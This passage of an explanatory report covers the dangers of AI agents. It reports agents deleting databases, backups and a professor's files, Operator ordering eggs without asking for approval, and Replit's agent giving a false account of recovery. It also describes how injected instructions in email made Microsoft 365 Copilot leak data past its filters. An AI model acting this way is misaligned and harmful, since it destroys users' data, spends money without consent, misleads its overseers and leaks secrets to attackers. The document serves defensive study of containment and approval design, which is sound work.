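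Backups need the same separation. Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same storage volume as the database, so the agent deleted both when it deleted the volume. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Cross points out that Dropbox kept its own history of the files where Claude could not alter it.

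A backup also lacks any data added since it was made. Prisma plans to address this with a service that backs up a database immediately before changing its structure. The agent would ask the service to make the change and would never have the database password.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a forgotten credential is dangerous. If the PocketOS token had expired after someone added the web domains, the agent could not have used it. Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Replit keeps a removed database for seven days before deleting it permanently, although restoring individual rows requires a different feature. For an inbox, the simplest equivalent is to let the agent archive messages but not delete them. The agent could still have archived the wrong messages in Yue's inbox, but she could have moved them back.

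Payments and sent emails have no equivalent of an archive, so protection has to come before the action.

### The smallest set of permissions for paying an invoice

The import business from the earlier example owes its carrier £3,860 on an invoice that replaced one for £4,180. An agent could pay the bill with the permissions below, if the mail program, the bank and the accounting program enforce them.

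| Permission | What it prevents | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Read the carrier's emails from the past month | Reading other mail; sending or deleting anything | Finding a correction from a new address, or a bookkeeper's note about the payment |
| Read the carrier's orders and delivery notes | Changing an order to match a wrong invoice | Correcting a real error in the order |
| Read the business account's transactions | Moving money while checking for earlier payments | Noticing a payment from another account |
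| Prepare one payment of up to £4,500 to the carrier's account on file, for the user to release | Paying a stranger, or preparing a second payment | Paying a carrier that has changed banks; trying again after the bank's page stalls |
| Add one ledger entry, without editing or deleting others | Damaging existing records | Correcting its own entry |
| Use all this access for one day only | Misuse after the task ends | Finishing the task if the user approves late |

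Under these permissions, the agent could still prepare a payment for the withdrawn invoice, because £4,180 is also below the £4,500 limit. If the user released that payment, the business would overpay by £320, but it would have paid a company it knows and could ask for the money back. If the agent had unrestricted access to the bank account, a mistake could cost the business its whole balance. A limit of exactly £3,860 would prevent the overpayment, but the user would first have to work out the correct amount, which is much of the job.

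Limiting which emails the agent can read could cause a mistake. Suppose the bookkeeper paid the carrier that morning from another account and mentioned it in an email. The agent cannot see the payment or the email, so it may prepare a second payment. The one-payment limit would not prevent this, because it counts only the agent's own payments. It would be sensible to let the agent read the bookkeeper's emails too, but each such exception gives it more private information and more text from other people.

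Few mail services let a user grant access to a single sender's messages. Instead, the user can set up a rule that forwards the carrier's emails to a separate mailbox and give the agent access only to that mailbox. Many business bank accounts can have a second user who prepares payments but cannot release them. Setting this up could take longer than paying one invoice by hand, so it makes most sense for a bill that arrives every month. For a single invoice, the user could copy the relevant documents into a folder, have the agent check them, and make the payment personally.

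## An assistant that reads strangers' messages: prompt injection and the cost of defending against it

Even an agent allowed to open only the carrier's emails is reading text from outside the business. A fraudster who breaks into the carrier's mailbox or forges its address could send an invoice with an added instruction for the agent to pay a different account. This is called prompt injection. It is mainly a problem for agents, because they fetch messages and web pages themselves and can act on them before anyone has read them.

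The user's request and the emails reach the model as text in the same context. The harness can label the emails as outside material, and developers train models to give such material less authority, but the model still has to interpret the label correctly every time.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into a form meant for something like a surname. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the surname to the database separately. Strict checks on the format of the input also protect against SQL injection, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that they don't work reliably on ordinary language. The grammar of "Please send the figures to our new accountant" doesn't show whether the request is fraudulent or normal.

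### Private data, outside text and a way out

An agent can leak secrets when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and a mail assistant normally has all three.

Taking away any one of them prevents the leak but makes the agent less useful. Without private data, it can compare hotels on the public web but can't check a bill against the ledger. If it reads only the business's own records, it can't process an incoming invoice. Losing the ability to send is often the smallest loss, because the agent can still draft a reply for the user to send. But it's easy to overlook some of the ways an agent can send information, such as calendar invitations and shared documents.

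The combination applies to theft of information, but an agent with permission to delete files or make payments can do damage even if no private data leaves the business.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can open. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal information by sending an employee one email.

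The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, its search could bring the outsider's email into the context along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email then made Copilot include sensitive details in its answer, and displaying the answer sent them to the attacker. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so a list of its tools would not have revealed this route for leaking data.

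Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a restriction on which websites the application could contact. The researchers got past all three by finding forms of the attack that each one missed.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in commercial use. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real victims, so the case shows what an attacker could have done but not how often such attacks happen.

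Some of the fixes made Copilot less useful. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes some kinds of links and images from incoming messages, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain situations. The second measure is more thorough, but an employee who asks what a customer wanted may get an answer that leaves out the customer's email.

### Counting completed tasks and successful attacks

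An assistant can avoid injected emails by refusing to open any email, but then it can't handle email at all. A fair test of a defence therefore has to measure both how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent still completes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) provides such a test, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases.

The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or team chat. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains how each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The user might want a summary of unread emails sent to a team leader, while text inside one of the emails tries to make the agent send calendar entries to an outside server. Afterwards, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to see whether an email went out or money moved. The two results can occur in any combination:

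| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | The user gets the work safely | The user gets the work and may not notice the attack |
| **Task not completed** | Safe, but the user has to do the work | The user loses on both counts |

Suppose a defence reduces the number of tasks an agent completes from 80 in 100 to 60, and the number of attacks that succeed from 30 in 100 to 2. The benchmark makes this defence look more worthwhile than it would be in a real mailbox, where attacks are far rarer. If only one task in 1,000 involves an attack, then over 1,000 tasks the defence prevents an average of 0.28 successful attacks and leaves 200 more tasks unfinished. It is worth having only if one successful attack does more harm than about 700 unfinished tasks. That could be true of an agent with access to a company's bank account, but probably not of one that suggests restaurants.

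Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks and defences were relatively simple. Their original tasks also barely test how agents handle useful instructions from other people. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes such instructions and longer workflows. An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would therefore fail some of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks.

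### Attack rates in 2026

The security company Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian (2026) reports that in one contest, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to take control of 13 leading models without the user noticing. Each model was vulnerable to at least some of the attacks.

Gray Swan then turned contest entries into a benchmark of 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario. The estimate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

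VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Anthropic has since released stronger models and describes one of them, Claude Mythos 5.1, as its most robust up to that point on an external prompt injection benchmark.

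Google's published attack success rates cover older models. SecurityWeek reported that in one email scenario, an attack whose wording was repeatedly refined succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute rates. The security company PromptArmor describes its own *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which would mean that the model is hard to hijack but still vulnerable.

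| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5, email scenario | Repeated refinement | 53.6% |

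The companies used different attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts, so readers can't use the table to rank them. The results for Opus 4.6 also show that the same model can be very safe in one setting and easy to hijack in another.

Real malicious emails could succeed against GPT-6 Astra less often or more often than the 8.5% OpenAI reported. Gray Swan selected the attacks from contest entries, and most real attackers are presumably less skilled than the contestants. But the contests took place months before Astra's release, so someone who studied Astra itself might do better.

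In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks through outside material, up from 96.23%. This is weaker evidence, because the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. In another test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board filled with instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra followed them in none.

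### One per cent, a hundred times

An attacker can usually try again with almost no effort or expense, and by the pass@k formula, each extra attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, that chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
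| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model becomes ten times harder to hijack, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That helps a lot if each attempt takes a person an hour, but only a little if a program can send thousands of emails overnight.

Real attempts are not independent, as the figures for Opus 4.6 show. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 79% of the time. In the actual test, it took 200 attempts to reach almost the same rate. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack, while in others nearly every attempt failed. The agents on ShellBench showed the same pattern with ordinary work, failing repeatedly at particular tasks.

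Attackers also repeat themselves. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of recorded attacks may consist of many copies of one attack. A message that has already failed 99 times is much less likely to succeed on the next try than the average attack.

An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are stronger. Attacks on different people can also succeed together. If 1,000 businesses use the same agent, a message that works on one may work on most of the others. A 1% success rate could therefore mean ten hijacked businesses a day, or none on most days and hundreds on one day.

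### Training and filters

Training a model to resist injections is the defense that inconveniences users least. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate realistic injections, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. Attacks then succeeded less often, and the company found no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. OpenAI has a similar automated attacker, GPT-Red, which according to the company found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A model that withstands human testers may still have many weaknesses that a program can find.

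Zorz reports that training on a larger set of attacks left agents easier to hijack. Repeated attacks in the training data could explain this result. A model trained on the same attack thousands of times may learn to recognise its wording instead of learning whose instructions to follow.

Training a model to resist prompt injection can also make it ignore legitimate instructions. In OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task, for example, the agent had to follow chat messages that changed the rules. A model that learned to disregard all such messages would do worse on this task, even though it would resist injection better. The right response depends on who sent the message and what authority they have, and an agent often has little information about either.

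Filters check text before the model reads it, or check the model's output before it takes effect. Google trains its models to resist injections, and also uses classifiers to look for them, removes suspicious links, and asks the user for confirmation. A company can add filters without changing the model, and most users will never notice them. But a filter has to detect an attack to stop it, and Microsoft's did not detect EchoLeak. The safeguards around Opus 4.6 only cut successful attacks over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

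A stricter filter blocks more genuine mail. If a business receives 200 emails a day and its filter wrongly removes 1% of them, the agent misses two genuine emails daily. If one of those were the carrier's corrected invoice, the agent would pay £4,180 instead of £3,860, even with no attacker involved.

### CaMeL: one model plans, another reads

Some designs assume that injected text will sometimes fool a model, and limit what can happen when it does. Willison had proposed separating the model that plans and acts from the one that reads outside text. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how the original system works. For the freight invoice, it would go roughly like this:

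1. The planning model receives the user's request and none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the carrier's latest invoice, extract the amount, look up the carrier's account on file, and prepare the payment.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the amount, a second model reads the invoice and extracts it. This model can't call tools or send instructions to the planning model.
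4. The interpreter stores the amount with labels that record where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, a written policy checks the tool, the values going into it and their labels, and either allows the call or denies it.

Suppose the invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The second model may accept the instruction, but it can only return a value for the amount. The program has no step for forwarding mail, and nothing in the invoice can add one.

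Separation alone would not protect the values used in the plan. If the program took the account number from the invoice, a forged invoice could redirect the payment without changing any step. The labels let a policy refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email. Ordinary permissions can't restrict an action based on where its data came from. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an agent with permission to send email can still put sensitive data into a plausible-looking message.

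Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed modestly fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended system, 77% compared with 84%. CaMeL's protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so it also works against new attacks, as long as the policies are right.

The loss would be much larger for work in which the steps themselves arrive in a message. If the user writes "do what the bookkeeper asks in her email", the planning model cannot write the program, because it never sees the email. The same applies to filing a claim according to a guide on a website, or sorting out a customer's problem. The program can include branches only for situations the planning model thought of in advance, such as finding two invoices.

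A user could read the bookkeeper's email and copy the steps into the request, which makes them trusted instructions. This is reasonable for a short email, but the user has then done part of the assistant's job. Letting the planning model read the email would save the user this work, but whoever controlled the bookkeeper's mailbox could then control the plan.

CaMeL also doesn't verify the contents of an email. A forged invoice for £4,400 would still produce a payment request for that amount unless a policy compares the invoice with the order. Someone has to write these policies for each tool, and a policy that is too strict will block legitimate work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it difficult to guarantee in advance where information will flow. The paper recommends CaMeL for companies that can't retrain a model themselves, because using it doesn't require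 changing the model.

### Containing attacks and making them rarer

Official guidance mostly assumes that prompt injection will remain possible. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection, because a language model does not inherently separate instructions from data. It advised them to limit what a hijacked system can do, using safeguards that don't depend on the model. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models.

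Much of the defence against prompt injection predates language models. Reddy and Gujral match each stage of EchoLeak to controls in the US government's standard security catalogue. These include least privilege, checks on where information may flow, and records that an investigator could use to see what happened, and none of them requires a model that can recognise an attack.

Optimists can point to falling attack rates. GPT-6 Astra's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was less than a third of that of its predecessor, released a few months earlier. In an informal challenge, people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none got it to reveal a secret. Willison (2026) wrote that developers' training appears to make attacks much harder, but still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

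If those 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally good, they would show with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 0.05%. They were neither, so the real upper limit is unknown. In Anthropic's computer-use test, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the same model, so there is good reason not to assume the result holds in other settings.

The case for containment holds even as attacks succeed less often. Lower success rates make it sensible to delegate more tasks in which a mistake does little harm or can be reversed, such as sorting mail or drafting replies. They are a poor reason to give an agent unrestricted access to a bank account, because an attacker can choose when and how often to try, and one success may be enough. Justifying that access would take tests by skilled attackers who know the current model and have time to adapt to it, a much harder test than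 fifteen attempts with attacks from an earlier contest.

The narrow permissions set out earlier would prevent most of the damage to the import business. Even a completely hijacked agent could not email the mailbox's contents to anyone or pay a stranger. It could still prepare an inflated payment to the carrier, add a false ledger entry and write a report that makes both look correct. The user would therefore have to check the amount against the order before releasing the money, without relying on the agent's report.

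## Consumer assistants that must ask before acting: Siri, Operator, Dots and Muse

A company whose agent is right most of the time can delay it until it improves, or release it and have it ask the user before doing anything serious. Apple postponed its personalised Siri in 2025. OpenAI and Meta have released agents that can send emails and spend money, and both companies rely partly on approval prompts to prevent serious mistakes. Many people now depend on those prompts. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half.

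### Apple postpones Siri

In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could use a person's messages, emails and apps. A user asked when her mother would land, and Siri found the flight in an email and looked up its arrival time. It then found a lunch plan her mother had mentioned in a message. Apple also promised actions across apps, such as improving a photo and adding it to a note.

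In March 2025 Apple announced that these features would take longer than it had expected. Bloomberg reported that month that Robby Walker, a senior manager on Siri, had told staff the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. In June, Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, said the company had a working version but could not make it reliable enough in time. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini, and promised the more personal Siri for that year.

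Walker's figures are second-hand, and it is unclear what counted as working properly, but they show why a good demonstration was not enough. If a user makes five requests a day and each has an 80% chance of succeeding, at least one fails on about two days in three. Approval prompts would have caught only some of these failures. If Siri gives a wrong arrival time, the user goes to the airport at the wrong hour, but Siri has not sent, bought or deleted anything that the user could have been asked to approve.

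### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. The company graded Operator's actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they were to reverse. The *Operator system card* gives the example of mistakenly ordering the wrong shoes, which could inconvenience and frustrate the user. Operator was supposed to ask for approval before any significant step, such as placing an order.

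In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked Operator to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. It ordered a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for $31.43, including fees, without asking him. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator's safeguard had failed and said the company would improve it.

The order shows a weakness in the design, though a single case doesn't show how often this happened. OpenAI had trained the model to ask before a purchase, but the model had to recognise for itself that it had reached one. When it failed to, nothing else stopped the order. The confirmation requirement was no more binding than the freeze Lemkin had declared in his messages to Replit's agent.

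OpenAI folded Operator into the broader ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and warned that the new product "can still make mistakes", according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product too, and now directs people to ChatGPT Work for long tasks and to a cloud browser for some web tasks, according to its page *ChatGPT agent*. At launch, the cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It could compare egg prices, but the user would have to place the order. This restriction prevents unwanted purchases more dependably than a confirmation does, but it is less convenient because the agent cannot finish the job.

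### What Dots and Muse may do

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is an agent inside ChatGPT that has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user has connected. Dots also work with the office chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*). On 2 December OpenAI lowered the subscription required for Dots from $100 to $20 a month and opened Dots to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

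Muse is similar, and free for most uses. People can connect it to email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps, according to ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. Meta (2026) says Muse can fill in forms, book travel and negotiate for the user, and keeps working after the user closes the app.

Meta and OpenAI have both added a check that does not depend on the agent asking first. In Muse, a separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta gives emails and purchases as examples of actions that need the user's approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes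 a separate check before a dot acts, as well as custom rules that users can set.

A check like this would probably have stopped the egg order, since a purchase is easy to recognise. It is less likely to stop a payment on a withdrawn invoice, because the payee is genuine, the amount is plausible and the user did ask for the payment. To catch the error, the checking system would need access to the later invoice.

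ChatGPT users can also choose how often it asks. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a guide that does not mention Dots, lists four settings for connected apps. Applied to the freight invoice, they would work roughly like this:

| Setting | Searching email and opening records | Adding the ledger entry | Making the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
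| Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead | May ask | Probably asks or refuses |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, if the app supports it |

The last setting cannot be chosen as a general default, but some apps and accounts offer it. Some approval cards also have an "Always allow" button, which ends repeated prompts for that account. A user tired of interruptions can give up much of the protection with one click, although OpenAI does not offer the button for actions that need extra safety review.

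### What the companies say about mistakes

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes the agents as "built to handle everything". Before the December expansion, the company told reporters it had worked with subscribers on the more expensive plan to make Dots more reliable and capable, but Forlini's report includes no failure rate.

*LifeVal*, OpenAI's own benchmark, has 169 everyday tasks, ranging from finding childcare to handling government paperwork. GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered Dots at launch, scored 80.6%. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3%, and GPT-5.6 scored 80.0% at about half of Astra's estimated cost. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), a summary on PyTorch's Korean forum, points out that outsiders can't reproduce the scores because OpenAI has not published the full list of tasks, the grading method or the test environment.

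The 80.6% is also an average reward over repeated attempts. If LifeVal gives partial credit, Astra fully completed a smaller share of errands. On ShellBench, which does not count partial credit, Astra passed 62.5% of tasks. A dot also does not always use Astra, because in November OpenAI began sending some tasks to models that need less computing power. By OpenAI's own measurement, one of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as Astra on the harder everyday tasks. A cheaper model isn't necessarily worse, since GPT-6.1 Sol came within about a point of Astra on ShellBench, but users can't assume that the best model's score applies to their dot.

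Meta's launch announcement gives no error rate for Muse either, and the ShellBench scores are for Meta's models, not for Muse with its own harness and Sentinel. The announcement does describe several ways to find or limit mistakes. Muse shows a full record of what it has done and plans to do. It pays with a single-use card number, which hides the user's real card details from the shop. Its payment service covers lost or damaged items and offers free returns on eligible purchases.

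Free returns could make a wrong order fairly harmless if the item is eligible and the user notices in time. There is no similar remedy for an email that tells a friend about a surprise party, so Muse's prompt before sending has to prevent more of the harm than its prompt before buying.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic found that people using Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. Techlicious cites this figure in an article on Muse and says Anthropic links it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Techlicious expects the same from Muse's users, who want an agent so that they can avoid tedious work.

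The figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times and one of the actions is wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the prompts, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would approve 98.8% on average, and someone who approves without reading would approve 100%. These rates differ by at most two percentage points, although the first reviewer prevents every mistake and the last prevents none. To measure attention, a company would have to place known mistakes among the prompts and count how many users catch.

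An older study of phone users, *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), measured attention more directly and found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. Just 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The permission screens listed general rights, such as network access. A card that proposes to pay £3,860 to a named carrier is much easier to understand, so people may well do better with it, particularly if they see only a few cards that day.

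Developers of coding agents have their own reasons to ask for approval less often. A conference talk summarised by AI Engineer argued that a usable agent can't request approval for every command that lists files, and that confirmations can become so routine that people approve them without judgement. OpenAI also complains about the time lost to approvals. In Codex, it addresses this with Auto-review, in which a separate agent reviews requests to act outside a restricted workspace. The reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the company's security policy and the action's likely effect.

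With Auto-review, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Sessions that would each have produced 50 prompts would instead average one prompt in every four sessions. The reviewing agent approves about 99% of requests. Like the 93% approval rate for people, this doesn't measure how many bad actions get through, and OpenAI's *Permission modes* warns that Auto-review can make mistakes. The reviewing agent doesn't get bored after many requests, as a person might, so its weakness is more likely to be consistently missing one kind of mistake, especially if it shares the blind spots of the agent it reviews.

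### Fifty prompts and one wrong action

Suppose again that an agent proposes 50 actions, one of them harmful, and that the user catches 60% of errors. The harmful action gets through 40% of the time, after up to 50 interruptions. If two of the actions are harmful and the user catches each independently, at least one gets through 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²).

An agent can ask the user about every action, ask only about actions that are costly or hard to reverse, or do all the preparation and present a finished draft. The figures below are invented, but they show what each arrangement depends on. They assume that the user spends 20 seconds on each of 50 prompts in the first arrangement, one minute on each of five prompts in the second, and five minutes on the draft in the third.

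| What the user reviews | Interruptions | Total time | Chance of catching the harmful action | Chance that it gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 50 | 17 minutes | 60% | 40% |
| Only the five riskiest actions | 5 | 5 minutes | 80% × 90% = 72% | 28% |
| One finished draft | 1 | 5 minutes | 75% | 25% |

In the second row, the software has an 80% chance of including the harmful action among the five it asks about, and the user, who has fewer prompts to read, catches 90% of the errors shown. At that level of attention, asking about five actions catches more errors than asking about all 50 only if the software picks out the harmful one more than two-thirds of the time (0.6 ÷ 0.9). Sorting actions by risk therefore matters as much as the user's attention. The sorting can go wrong, since software could easily have rated the Prisma command that erased a live database as low-risk.

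If the sorting is good, the 28% overstates the danger, because the mistakes that never reach the user are mostly minor or reversible. An agent wastes a few seconds if it reads the wrong email, but £320 if it pays the wrong invoice.

Companies differ on when an agent must ask for approval. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says the company's agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service. By default, OpenAI's workplace agents also ask before making changes, but OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says the person who builds an agent can change this default. A colleague who uses the agent may then get fewer approval requests than they would have chosen.

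Reviewing a draft can help users notice steps the agent missed, an advantage the table leaves out. An approval prompt appears when an agent tries to do something, so it can't reveal a step the agent never attempts. Many failures on ShellBench and SaaS-Bench were omissions of this kind. Users reading a draft can notice that the note names no files or that nobody has checked for an earlier payment, provided they remember what they wanted.

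Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, uses both approval prompts and drafts. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* says that when a user asks in chat for an email from the Bot's own address, the Bot sends it once an automatic review allows it, and shows an approval card if the review requires one. If the email comes from a scheduled routine or responds to an incoming message, it stays a draft until the user presses "Send". This division is sensible because an email that nobody has just asked for is more likely to be unwanted, and an incoming message may contain an injected instruction.

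Drafts suit work whose effects can all wait until the end. An agent can draft a payment, a reply or a shopping basket, but it can't negotiate a phone bill in draft, because each offer depends on the company's answer to the last one. Waiting for approval can also make a task fail. When background work prompts Grok Bot to show an approval card, it expires after 30 minutes, so a user in a meeting may come back to find that nothing has happened.

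### Protection or extra work

Approval prompts let people use an agent that is too unreliable to act alone. Suppose one in 20 of the payments an agent prepares is wrong, which is too many for a business to accept. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors reduces the rate to one in 100. If checking a payment takes one minute and preparing it by hand takes 15, the business still saves most of the preparation time. The reviewer also learns which jobs the agent handles well and can stop checking the safest of them. On this view, approval prompts are a practical solution while agents are useful but imperfect, and Apple could have released some of Siri's promised actions earlier by adding them.

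The opposing view is that prompts return the work to the user and provide less protection than they appear to. To judge whether £4,180 is the right amount, the user has to open the mailbox, find both invoices and compare them with the order, which is most of what they wanted the agent to do. A user who skips this and taps "Allow" has not checked the payment but is recorded as having approved it. The company can then treat the mistake as the user's, even though the user could not have noticed it from the card.

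xAI tells users not to approve an action if they can't identify its target or effect, and to ask the Bot for an explanation or a draft instead. The advice not to approve is sound. The explanation, however, comes from the agent that proposed the action, and Replit's agent was wrong when it told Lemkin that he could not restore his data. An agent that has picked the wrong invoice will probably explain the payment clearly and confidently, using the wrong invoice as its evidence.

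The favourable view is more convincing when the card shows everything the user needs to decide. Someone who asked for a price comparison can see that an order for eggs is a mistake, so a prompt would almost certainly have saved Fowler $31.43. The critical view is stronger when the decision depends on documents that the card doesn't show. A prompt for the freight payment would protect the user far better if the accounting software, rather than the agent, added a note that the carrier had sent a second invoice, for £3,860, two days after the first.
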